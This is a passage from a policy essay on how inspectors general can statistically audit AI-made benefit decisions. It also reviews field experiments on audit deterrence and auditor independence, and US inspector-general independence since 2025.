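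Under GAO's manual, auditors may select items that look risky, but it is "incorrect" to project the results onto items they did not test. To draw a conclusion about the whole, they can combine those results with a random sample of everything else. An OIG that reviews only flagged items, however many, has not sampled the rest and so cannot draw that conclusion.

### The decisions that the AI auditor passed

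In the example, the AI auditor missed 100 faults among the 979,120 decisions it did not flag. To look for them, the OIG has to do back-checks, in which a person independently examines cases the AI auditor has already examined. About one unflagged decision in 9,800 is faulty, so the OIG needs roughly 29,000 back-checks to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the missed faults.

Few OIGs have the resources for that. Suppose one does 500 back-checks and finds nothing, which will happen 95% of the time. By the discovery sampling formula, this rules out a fault rate above about 0.6% in the unflagged decisions. But a 0.6% rate would mean more than 5,800 missed faults, and an AI auditor that caught 900 faults and missed 5,800 would have a detection rate of 13%. So 500 clean back-checks can barely distinguish an auditor that catches 90% of faults from one that catches 13%. This matters most if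 the AI auditor tends to miss the same cases as the agency model, because those faults will all be among the unflagged decisions.

Planting faults is a way to measure the detection rate with less work. The OIG could write 200 claims with known faults and mix them in with the real ones. If the AI auditor flagged 180, the OIG could put the auditor's detection rate at 90%, give or take about four percentage points. Like experiments on the agency model, this test covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant, so the OIG might greatly overestimate how well its auditor detects faults in real claims.

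### Correcting the AI auditor's total

The AI auditor's 20,880 flags are a very bad estimate of the number of faults, which is 1,000. An OIG can correct the total if people read a random sample of all the decisions, flagged and unflagged. For each sampled decision, let *Y* be 1 if the person finds a fault and 0 otherwise, and let *F* be 1 if the AI auditor flagged it and 0 otherwise. The estimated fault rate is then

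(share of all decisions flagged) + (average of *Y* − *F* in the sample)

Each fault that the AI auditor missed counts as +1 in the average, each false alarm as −1, and each agreement as 0. Suppose people read 10,000 decisions and find one missed fault and 200 false alarms. The average is −199 ÷ 10,000, or −1.99%. Adding this to the 2.088% of all decisions that the AI auditor flagged gives a corrected rate of 0.098%, or 980 faults per million decisions. This is close to the true rate, although the AI auditor's own total was too high by a factor of about 21.

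Statisticians call this the difference estimator, and auditors have used it in financial audits for decades. GAO's guide gives the example of an agency whose records show that it paid $5.1 million for 10,000 small purchases. Auditors examine 50 of them and find that the agency should have paid an average of $70.60 less per purchase. Subtracting that from every purchase gives a corrected total of about $4,394,000, with a margin of error of about $137,000. If the auditors had ignored the records and scaled up the correct amounts for the same 50 purchases, the margin would have been $726,000. A small sample was enough to correct the records because the errors were similar in size.

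Machine-learning researchers have recently adopted the method under the name "prediction-powered inference". *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the two formulas are identical when estimating an average and traces the older one to a 1976 paper. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the new name, also identifies its estimator as the difference estimator. The older literature is useful to an OIG because it covers practical questions such as which files to read.

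The correction makes the estimate right on average, however bad the AI auditor is. Even an auditor that flagged decisions by tossing a coin would not bias the result, because the correction uses the sample to estimate the auditor's errors. But a bad auditor makes the estimate less precise. The sample size an OIG needs for a given margin of error is proportional to the variance, a measure of how much values spread around their average. This is the variance of *Y* for a plain sample, which ignores the AI auditor, and the variance of *Y* − *F* for the difference estimator.

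Suppose 10% of decisions are faulty and the AI auditor has the same error rates as before. The variance of *Y* is 0.10 × 0.90, or 0.09. The AI auditor misses faults in 1% of all decisions and raises false alarms in 1.8%, so *Y* − *F* is nonzero in 2.8% of decisions and its variance is about 0.028. For the same margin of error, the OIG needs 31% as many files as it would with a plain sample. If it reads 3,000 files, its margin of error is 0.6 percentage points instead of 1.1.

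### When faults are rare

When 0.1% of decisions are faulty, the same method needs about 20 times as many files as a plain sample for the same margin of error. The AI auditor is no less accurate than before, but its false alarms now outnumber the faults by about 20 to one, and the correction has to estimate those false alarms from the sample to subtract them.

The earlier sample of 10,000 decisions contained 200 false alarms, the expected number, but a sample with 220 would not be unusual. The average of *Y* − *F* would then be −2.19%, and the corrected fault rate would be −0.1%, or about minus 1,000 faults. The estimate would be off by twice the true number of faults.

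*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the variance of *Y* − *F* as the variance of *Y* plus the variance of *F*, minus twice their covariance, which measures how closely the two move together. In the example, the variance of *Y* is 0.001 and the variance of *F* is 0.020. The covariance is less than 0.001, so the flags add 0.020 to the variance and remove less than 0.002.

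One remedy is to count each flag as only part of a fault. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version of the estimator in which a weight, λ, multiplies *F* wherever it appears:

λ × (share of all decisions flagged) + (average of *Y* − λ*F* in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the ordinary difference estimator, and a weight of 0 leaves out the AI auditor's flags. The estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance. The best weight is the covariance of *Y* and *F* divided by the variance of *F*, which for yes-or-no flags equals the fault rate among flagged decisions minus the rate among unflagged ones. This weight is 0.82 when 10% of decisions are faulty and 0.043 when 0.1% are. With these weights, the OIG needs 28% as many files as with a plain sample at the 10% fault rate and 96% as many at the 0.1% rate. At the lower rate, the main benefit of weighting is that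 it avoids the much larger sample the ordinary difference estimator would need.

In practice, the OIG does not know the best weight and has to estimate it, often from the same files it uses for the final estimate. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the correlation between the predictions and the truth is too weak for the sample size, errors in the estimated weight make the result worse than a plain sample. For data that follow a bell curve, the correlation has to exceed 1 ÷ √(*n* − 2), or about 0.14 for 50 files. Using the same files to choose the weight and make the estimate can also produce a margin of error that is too narrow. In an experiment with 20 labelled examples of protein data, the interval contained the true value only 87% of the time. Splitting the files into halves, and using each half to set the weight for the other, largely avoids this problem.

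Rare faults make the weight especially hard to estimate. At a fault rate of 0.1%, a sample of 500 files contains no faults 61% of the time, and the estimated weight is then zero. In its guide, GAO tells auditors not to use difference estimation without at least 10 cases in which the record and the audit disagree, and notes that some statisticians want 30. It also sets a minimum percentage of disagreements, which for 3,000 files is 165. Neither invented example would meet that minimum, since the AI auditor and the human readers would disagree on about 84 files in one and 60 in the other. The guide's rule is meant for differences in dollar amounts, so it may be too strict for yes-or-no findings, but an OIG that departed from it would need a statistician to justify the decision.

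### Reading flagged and unflagged decisions separately

The better remedy for rare faults is to change which files people read. Stratified sampling divides the decisions into groups, called strata, and takes a separate random sample from each. An OIG could put flagged decisions in one stratum and unflagged ones in another, estimate the fault rate in each, and combine the two rates, weighting each by the number of decisions in its stratum. The flags would then determine how the files are sampled, but a decision would count as faulty only if a person reading it found a fault.

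If the OIG samples the strata in proportion to their size, it gains as much as it would from the best weighting, without having to estimate a weight. It can do much better by reading more flagged decisions than their share of the total. Neyman allocation, a rule from 1934, gives each stratum a number of files proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) within it. Flagged decisions vary a lot because some are faulty and others sound, while unflagged decisions are nearly all sound. In both examples, the rule assigns 30% of the reading to flagged decisions and 70% to unflagged ones.

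| Method | Files needed if 10% are faulty | Files needed if 0.1% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random sample | 100 | 100 |
| Difference estimator, unweighted | 31 | 1,970 |
| Difference estimator, best weight | 28 | 96 |
| Strata sampled in proportion to size | 28 | 96 |
| Strata with Neyman allocation | 20 | 20 |

The last row is the same in both columns because, with this allocation, the saving does not depend on how common faults are. If *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate, the OIG needs this fraction of a plain sample:

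(√(*d* × *f*) + √((1 − *d*) × (1 − *f*)))²

With *d* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.02, it comes to 0.2. An OIG that reads 3,000 files would estimate the number of faults in the million decisions with a margin of error of about 500, compared with 1,100 for a plain sample and 5,000 for the unweighted difference estimator.

This takes some discipline, because staff will naturally want to read more flagged files. If they spent 90% of their time on flagged files instead of 30%, the estimate would be no more precise than one from a plain sample, but they would find about 116 faults in the 3,000 files instead of 39. An OIG has to weigh helping the people in the flagged files against knowing how many other people are affected.

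The margin of 500 also needs a warning, because a standard calculation can report a margin that is too narrow. With the recommended split, people read 2,100 unflagged decisions and have an 81% chance of finding no faults in them. The calculation then treats all unflagged decisions as free of faults, but finding zero faults in 2,100 files is consistent with up to about 1,400 missed faults. The OIG should report that upper limit separately.

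In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) recommend proportional sampling within strata as a starting point. They took collections of AI outputs that people had already judged, hid the human judgements, and tested ways of choosing which ones to reveal. Once they had divided the outputs into ten strata by an automatic score, adding the best fixed correction of the difference-estimator type reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Uneven allocation helped more in some collections but made the estimates worse in others, where the automatic judge was confident about outputs on which people's judgements varied. Proportional sampling is therefore a safe start for an OIG, but the table shows that it gains little when faults are rare, so an OIG looking for rare faults has more reason to risk uneven allocation.

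Liu and colleagues also tried using a small pilot sample to decide the allocation. For 17 of 19 question-answering systems, a cautious version of this method gave more accurate estimates than allocation from the scores alone. But intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 88% to 94% of the time. An OIG that published such an interval as a 95% interval would overstate its certainty.

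If the AI auditor gives each decision a risk score instead of a flag, the OIG can vary each decision's chance of selection. A common method tosses a weighted coin for each decision, so the number selected varies, which is awkward for an office with a fixed number of staff. Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, instead use a method that in effect repeats the tosses until they select exactly the intended number. They prove that in large samples this is at least as precise as the common method. They also found that a plain random sample can be more precise than both if the scores are very bad. A selected decision that had a one-in-10,000 chance of selection counts as 10,000 decisions in the estimate, so a single fault among the supposedly safe decisions can distort the whole result.

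### Model versions and human mistakes

All of these corrections assume that the AI auditor makes the same kinds of errors on the files that people read as on the rest. Mozer points out that suppliers of language models often update them without notice. If people check the AI auditor's work from January and the supplier changes the model in February, the January correction may be wrong for every later month. An OIG therefore needs to record the versions of both its own auditor and the agency's model, and to treat each combination as a separate stratum with its own sample. If one has 12 versions in a year and the other has four, there could be 15 combinations.

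The same problem arises in comparisons between groups of claimants. Suppose an agency wrongly denies 5% of claims with typed letters and 5% of claims with scanned letters, but the AI auditor flags 5% of the typed claims and only 2% of the scanned ones. A single correction for all claims raises both figures by the same amount, so the rate of wrongful denial still appears three percentage points lower for scanned claims. Mozer shows that reading more files does not reduce this kind of bias. The OIG has to estimate a separate correction for each group, which it can do only for groups it has thought to compare.

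The human readers can be wrong too. GAO's guide compares this to weighing people on a scale that is one pound off. A larger sample gives a more precise answer, but it is still a pound out. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling (2026)* describes a system for online platforms that uses risk scores only to guide the sampling and takes its findings from a language model. Random sampling keeps the choice of items from biasing the result, but it cannot correct the model's errors. An OIG that used a second AI system for its back-checks would have the same problem. So would one whose human readers never opened scanned letters. Whenever the AI auditor correctly flagged a claim because of a scanned letter, those readers would record a false alarm.

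## Field experiments on audit coverage and auditor independence

A good sample can estimate how many decisions are faulty, but it can't show whether auditing makes officials behave better. Economists have tested this with human auditors, mostly by raising the chance of an audit in some places but not others, and in one case by changing who chose and paid the auditors. The experiments took place in Indonesia, Brazil and India and dealt with theft and pollution rather than benefit claims, so the effect sizes probably won't carry over to an American agency. It is more useful to ask why audits worked on some kinds of wrongdoing and not others.

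### When the threat of an audit deters

Suppose an official can gain *G* by breaking a rule. Auditors examine the official's work with probability *a*, recognise and prove the violation with probability *d* if they do examine it, and then impose a penalty that costs the official *P*. An official who cares only about the money will obey the rule if

*a* × *d* × *P* > *G*

This reasoning, which goes back at least to a 1974 paper by the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler, explains why coverage looks so attractive. If an official can steal $2,000 and auditors can prove half of the thefts they examine, the penalty has to exceed $100,000 to deter theft when they examine 4% of projects, but only $4,000 when they examine every project. If they can prove only one theft in 40, the penalty has to exceed $80,000 even with complete coverage.

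### Village roads in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Olken studied 608 villages on Java that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. The average project cost about $8,900. In 283 of the villages, officials learned before construction began that the government's audit agency would certainly audit them and read the results aloud at a village meeting. In the rest, the chance of an audit stayed at about 4%. Olken randomized the audits by subdistrict rather than by village because officials in neighbouring villages talk to one another.

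To measure theft without relying on the auditors, engineers dug ten holes in each road and estimated how much material it contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers what they had earned. Olken then compared the road's estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. He also built four short test roads to measure how much sand and rock is lost during construction when nobody steals any.

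Missing spending on the roads averaged 27.7% in villages without the audit threat and 19.2% in villages with it. Olken puts the effect at about eight percentage points. Five of his six main estimates lie between 7.6 and 9.1 points, but the sixth is only 4.8 and could be due to chance. The threat itself seems to have reduced the missing spending, since the engineers measured the roads before the final audits, and villages also audited during construction did no better than those that had only been warned.

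Almost a fifth of the money was still missing where an audit was certain. The auditors do not seem to have taken bribes on a large scale, because their scores for village administration matched the engineers' findings fairly well. They reported at least one problem in 90% of villages. Most problems were lapses in procedure, such as a badly kept expenditure ledger (50% of villages) or a failure to follow purchasing rules (38%), and few if any would have supported a prosecution. So *a* had risen to 1, but *d* × *P* was still small. Olken estimates that audits brought missing spending down to about 6% where the village head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose from a bad report.

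Some of the wrongdoing may have shifted to hiring, because the auditors inspected the accounts and the road but not the list of workers. When a village faced an audit, the chance of getting paid work on the road rose by 14 percentage points for relatives of the project head and by eight for relatives of village officials, compared with other villagers. On average, 30% of households had someone working on the road. Olken thinks the jobs probably replaced some of the stolen money, though officials nervous about an audit might also hire relatives because they are reliable. But he found no similar rise among villagers with many social ties, who should also be reliable, and officials' relatives were more likely to get the better-paid jobs. He calls this evidence suggestive.

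Even without an audit, officials had chosen a kind of theft that was hard to check. The prices in their accounts were close to market prices, and all of the missing money came from overstated quantities. Anyone can look up the price of gravel, but measuring how much of it is in a road requires digging. An AI auditor that compared the invoices with a price list would have passed nearly every village.

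Olken also tried to get villagers to do the monitoring. He invited hundreds of them to the meetings where officials explained how they had spent the money. This raised attendance by about 40% but had no clear effect on total missing spending. In some villages, the invitations came with anonymous comment forms. When schools handed out the forms, missing spending fell by an estimated five to nine percentage points, though not every version of that estimate is statistically significant. When neighbourhood heads with ties to the village government handed them out, missing spending did not fall and the comments were more favourable. An OIG that depends on complaints therefore has reason to consider who distributes its complaint forms.

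Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, built on Olken's experiment and found that these efforts to involve villagers considerably reduced missing spending where there was no audit, but had no effect where there was one. They argue that once credible auditors arrive, people leave the monitoring to them. If so, an OIG that announces that an AI auditor reads every file might receive fewer complaints from the public, in addition to the complaints it loses as agencies replace their staff.

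### Lotteries in Brazil

Since 2003 Brazil's federal audit agency has chosen municipalities by public lottery and audited how they spent federal money. In 2009 it let two economists add an experiment, described in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018). The agency drew 120 municipalities at random and wrote to tell their mayors that it would audit 30 of the 120 a year later. This gave each a 25% chance of an audit, compared with about 5% a year for the other 5,400 or so municipalities. The agency then audited 30 of the 120 and 90 of the others.

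The extra audit risk reduced the share of purchases with evidence of corruption by about 15 percentage points, and the share of audited money involved in corrupt purchases by about 10 points. The second figure is rough because auditors often did not report how much money an irregularity affected, so Zamboni and Litschig counted the whole amount under inspection. Most of the improvement came in purchases where officials could restrict who could bid. Open auctions had less corruption to begin with, and the extra risk did not change it.

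The same risk had no detectable effect on local health services or on a cash benefit for poor families. The health services had plenty of room to improve, since patients complained of absent doctors and of clinics that were shut during opening hours. Zamboni and Litschig explain the difference by what an audit adds. Suppose an official who breaks a rule has a probability *p*₁ of punishment if there is an audit and *p*₀ if there is not. Raising the chance of an audit by Δ then raises the expected penalty by

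Δ × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *P*

Purchasing officials must document every step, so an audit produces evidence that a court can use, and the officials risk prison. Clinic staff can lose their jobs at worst, and when patients say the clinic was closed and the staff say it was open, the auditor can't tell who is right. So *p*₁ is hardly higher than *p*₀. With the cash benefit, *p*₀ may already be high, because neighbours and local administrators can see how many children a family has. Few families were breaking the rules even without the added risk.

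This explanation fits all three results, but it remains an interpretation because the experiment did not vary penalties or standards of proof. The audits covered federal transfers that made up about a third of a municipality's revenue, and Zamboni and Litschig can't rule out that dishonest officials stole from the rest instead or waited until the year of higher audit risk was over.

Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, tested whether an audit reduces later corruption. By early 2015 the lotteries had produced 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so some had been audited more than once. For audits between 2006 and 2013, the researchers compared municipalities that had been audited before with those undergoing their first audit. The lotteries determined which municipalities were in each group, and both groups faced the same risk of selection. Auditors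 found about 8% less corruption, measured by the number of irregularities, in municipalities that had been audited before, but no reduction in mismanagement.

An earlier audit also made police action against corruption or a conviction 20% more likely. Avis and colleagues fitted a model to the data that attributes 72% of the fall in corruption to fear of legal consequences, and much less to voters' reactions. Where local radio or newspapers could carry the news, having one more audited neighbour also reduced a municipality's own corruption by 7.5%. Mayors did not know how many lotteries there would be, and they apparently judged the risk by what happened nearby.

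Both Brazilian studies measure the corruption that auditors found, whereas Olken used samples dug from the roads. Mayors who had been audited once might have hidden corruption better before the next audit. Avis and colleagues tested for this and found no support for it, but some doubt remains because the auditors' findings are also the measure of whether audits work.

Zamboni and Litschig summarise other trials, which have had mixed results. Puerto Rican municipalities that had an audit just before an election reduced corruption by about 67%, but by the next round of audits they were no less corrupt than the others. In Ghana, most clinics that handed out bed nets were already following the rules, and the threat of an audit made no difference to them. In one Indian state, an outside organisation recorded whether nurses came to work. Absence fell at first, but after 18 months the scheme had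 no effect because its administrators had undermined it.

The trial closest to automation was in another Indian state, where a technology made it cheaper to monitor health workers' attendance. Absence fell for essentially the whole pilot, and fewer babies had a low birth weight. But recording attendance is much easier than judging a decision, and none of these trials tested an automated auditor that judged decisions.

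### Why an auditor might make a deal

In the Indonesian and Brazilian audits, central agencies sent the auditors, and the villages and towns could not choose them. Brazil's agency also recruits auditors by competitive examination, pays them well, sends them in teams and has headquarters pick the projects. If officials can influence the auditor, more audits may only lead to more bribes.

The economist Jean Tirole set out the problem in his 1986 paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*. An owner hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of something the worker would rather hide, and can conceal that proof but can't forge it. If reporting it would cost the worker *L* and earn the supervisor a smaller reward *R*, any payment for silence between *R* and *L* leaves both better off than an honest report. For example, if *L* is $10,000 and *R* is $2,000, both gain from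 a payment of $5,000. The payment could also be a promise of future business.

The owner can prevent the deal by raising the reward to at least *L*, or by giving the worker less to hide. Raising the penalty for the worker has a drawback, because it strengthens deterrence but also raises *L*, and with it the bribe the worker is willing to pay. Another remedy is to check the supervisor. If back-checks expose a share *b* of false reports, and exposure costs the supervisor *F*, the deal is worthwhile only if

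*L* > *R* + *b* × *F*

In the example, back-checks that expose 20% of false reports would stop the deal if the supervisor stood to lose more than $40,000.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to have an environmental audit every year. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these safeguards did not work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors had therefore probably not taken the measurements.

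Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator on 473 plants and changed the audit rules for about half of them. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for audit work, made unannounced visits to back-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

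Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old rules. To see what auditors had been doing, they compared how many of the auditors' readings and the back-check readings for particles in chimney smoke fell just below the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

| | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Back-check readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
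| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met this limit, while the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. For all pollutants together, auditors' readings were 29 percentage points more likely than back-checks to show compliance. The new rules cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as the 39% in the table suggests.

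The experiment also provides evidence that the new rules did more than attract better auditors. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules. The auditors evidently knew how to measure pollution and did so when they had a reason to.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new rules than in plants under the old ones, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for a good part of this difference, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Honest reports led only the dirtiest plants to clean up, which makes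 sense because those plants were the most likely to be penalised. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

### Why no single reform can take the credit

Every plant under the new rules got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. The sample was too small to test them separately, so the experiment can't show the effect of each one. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that the parts would work alone. If auditors got higher fees without back-checks, they could keep the money or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors business, which would work against the back-checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did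 not cover the cost of the measurements.

The evidence on accuracy-based pay and back-checks is weaker. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, although something else could have changed at the same time. In the final season, audit firms that had recently had a back-check also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that their work there might be checked too. Duflo and colleagues call this second result tentative.

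They roughly estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but the estimate leaves out some of the costs of cutting pollution. They also warn that the results might fade if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors. Olken similarly worries that villages in Indonesia might learn to bribe auditors who kept coming back, and he suggests rotating the auditors.

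### What carries over to an automated agency

The deterrence condition applies to the officials who configure the agency's model and the vendors who supply it. The threat of an audit doesn't make the model itself process claims more carefully, because it has no money or career to lose. The condition covers both deliberate abuse, such as an instruction to delay every claim from one city, and neglect. Suppose a vendor saves $300,000 by never testing its model on scanned letters. If the OIG audits one model in five each year and has an even chance of finding the fault, the vendor will run the tests only if the penalty exceeds $3 million. If an AI auditor tests every model and finds the fault 80% of the time, a penalty above $375,000 is enough. If the contract contains no penalty, better auditing gives the vendor no reason to run the tests, though it may still get the fault repaired.

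Full coverage by an AI auditor could easily end up like the Indonesian audits, with a finding in nearly every office and few that anyone can act on. A missing log entry is the equivalent of a badly kept ledger. To penalise someone, an OIG has to show who was responsible, and a vendor can blame the agency's settings while the agency blames the vendor's model. The Brazilian purchasing results suggest that an OIG can establish responsibility when each step is recorded. If the agency logs who changed the model's instructions, and when, an abuse of those instructions leaves evidence like the Brazilian purchasing records. A dispute over whether the model gave a surgeon's letter enough weight would be harder to settle from records, like the argument over whether the clinic was open.

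Wrongdoing could also shift to areas the auditor doesn't check, as it may have done in Java. If an AI auditor checks every denial, an agency that wants to save money could leave difficult claims pending instead of denying them. The OIG would need to monitor waiting times too, and it might do better not to announce everything its auditor examines. Gujarat's plants knew the date of each audit in advance and could have run their filters only on that day, so an OIG has good reason to submit its test claims through the ordinary channel without warning.

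The Gujarat experiment bears most directly on who should buy the AI auditor. An agency that picks its own will be tempted to choose a product that raises few flags, which it can describe as a low false alarm rate. The software can't take a bribe, but its supplier has the same reason to please the customer as the pollution auditors had. An OIG could instead draw a supplier at random from an approved list and pay it from a fund the agency doesn't control. The approved products would have to differ substantially, because random assignment doesn't correct a weakness they all share.

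How auditors are paid also matters. Auditors in Gujarat were paid for reports that agreed with the back-checks, and Brazil pays its auditors no bonus for finding irregularities. A contract that paid an AI supplier for each flag would reward false alarms.

Back-checks are the hardest part to copy. Under Gujarat's old rules, more than 40% of back-check readings were over the limit, so a modest number of visits was enough to expose a dishonest auditor. Faulty benefit decisions may be far too rare for a small sample to do the same, and back-checking 20% of a million claims would mean reading 200,000 files. An OIG would have to rely more on planted faults, which give a supplier the same reason to be careful as back-checks do only if its system cannot distinguish them from real claims.

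## The independence of inspectors general since 2025

Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly once the factories no longer chose or paid them. American inspectors general rely on a statute for similar separation from the agencies they oversee, and events since January 2025 have tested nearly every part of it. This matters for AI auditors because offices of inspector general would probably run many of them. Congress also wrote the safeguards to protect a person, and some of them would not protect software.

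### What the Inspector General Act protects

The Act requires presidents and agency heads to choose IGs "solely on the basis of integrity and demonstrated ability", regardless of their politics. The president nominates about half of them, including the IG of every Cabinet department, subject to Senate confirmation, according to *Report Outlines Contributions of Inspectors General Fired by Trump* (Cornett, 2025). Agency heads appoint the others.

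The president can remove an inspector general without cause but must notify both chambers of Congress 30 days beforehand. Since 2022, he has also had to give detailed reasons specific to the case. Congress cannot block the removal, but it can question it during those 30 days.

An IG's budget request appears separately in the president's budget, so Congress can see when the White House has asked for less than the IG wanted. The remaining safeguards are the IG's access to agency records and the ban on agencies editing the IG's reports.

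### The removals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025 the White House sent 18 removal notices, 17 to serving IGs and one to a deputy at the Treasury, where the IG's post was vacant. According to Cornett, the Treasury office received no reply when it explained that the deputy had never held the IG's job, and he carried on as before. On 11 February the president also fired the IG of the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID), a day after that office had warned that staff cuts were putting $489 million of food aid at risk.

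Seventeen inspectors general (IGs) lost their jobs in January, and the total reached 18 by mid-February. Counts of 19 include the Treasury. *Trump Administration's Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries* (Dorgelo, Romig and colleagues, 2025) counts only Senate-confirmed IGs, which gives 15 in the first week and a 17th in October. Two counts of 17 may therefore include different people.

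The emails gave "changing priorities" as the reason. Eight of the fired IGs sued, and government lawyers replied that the Act lets the president remove an IG "at any time and with no preconditions", because the notice rule is in a separate sentence. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that the president had broken the Act but refused to reinstate anyone. He could send the notice and remove them again a month later. To get their jobs back, the IGs had to show irreparable harm, and Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her view that losing 30 days of work "is not irreparable harm".

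Reyes also doubted whether Congress may limit the removal of IGs at all, calling it "a close call under the best of circumstances", according to TribLive. She paused the case to wait for the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. In July 2026, after that decision, she told both sides to prepare requests for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Storch v. Hegseth*. The court may still award the IGs back pay.

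The notice rule gave IGs little protection in court because it guarantees them only 30 days, though it works if Congress reacts. Ronald Reagan fired every presidentially appointed IG on his first day in office in 1981, then reappointed five after objections from both parties.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* settles

The law used to let a president fire members of the Federal Trade Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this restriction violates the separation of powers. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed it. They reasoned that officials who exercise executive power do so on the president's behalf, so he must be able to remove them at will.

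IGs never had this kind of protection, so the decision struck nothing out of the Inspector General Act, but it makes the Act harder to strengthen. In May 2026 Eichenthal and colleagues had suggested fixed terms for IGs and removal only for cause. A court would now probably reject a for-cause rule for the IG of a Cabinet department unless it decided that IGs do not exercise executive power. The justices declined to define the limits of that power and said that not every office Congress creates has it. IGs cannot make rules or decide claims, which supports the argument that they do not exercise executive power, but they do issue subpoenas and investigate crimes.

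The decision also leaves open whether Congress can require notice and reasons for removals. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says that even removal procedures for "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official, are in doubt. An 1886 precedent, *United States v. Perkins*, allows Congress to restrict the removal of inferior officers appointed by department heads. That might cover some IGs appointed by agency heads, but it does not obviously cover those appointed by the president.

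Two district judges have upheld such restrictions since *Slaughter*. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) describes one case, which concerned the chief financial officer of the federal disaster agency. The other, *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (Furman, 2026), concerned a federal prosecutor. Judge Furman thought the government's argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). Neither plaintiff was an IG, and Baker and colleagues expect the question to reach the Supreme Court soon.

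Eric Soskin, a former IG of the Transportation Department, filed a brief supporting the president against the fired IGs. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin*, Soskin (2025) argues that the Constitution makes removal at will the rule and that the few exceptions do not cover IGs.

### Fewer staff and fewer reports

The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) compares staffing and output at the Cabinet departments' OIGs with earlier levels. By the end of May 2026, the average office had 19% fewer staff than in December 2024, according to government personnel data. Between October 2025 and March 2026, it issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports than it had averaged from 2020 to 2024.

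The staffing figure is the most reliable of the three. In its count of reports, the Partnership gives a review of one clinic the same weight as an audit of a national programme. It appears to average the departments' percentages rather than add up their reports, which would give a small office as much influence as a large one. Education's OIG issued 66% fewer audit reports, while two departments issued more. The government was also shut down for 43 days, almost a quarter of that half-year. The Partnership cites the shutdown to explain why some reports were late, but not why there were fewer of them. The baseline may be high too, because pandemic programmes gave OIGs extra work and money.

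Still, the three offices that lost the largest share of their staff also had the largest falls in investigative reports:

| Department | Change in OIG staff | Change in investigative reports |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −31% | −55% |
| Education | −28% | −54% |
| Housing and Urban Development | −25% | −59% |

The Partnership says OIGs cut investigations first when they lose staff because they can choose which ones to open. That would be a mistake at an automated agency, because the office would keep its routine audits but lose much of its ability to find out who gave the model which instructions.

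Offices of inspector general (OIGs) lost staff after resignation offers and hiring freezes, not because Congress cut their budgets. The administration asked for cuts of up to 30% for some OIGs in fiscal year 2026, but the Partnership finds that Congress has on average declined to make them. The Social Security Administration's OIG lost about 14% of its staff in six months, including some who moved to field offices to take claims. Submitting a separate budget request does not help an OIG that has enough money but can't hire.

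### Refused records and missing pages

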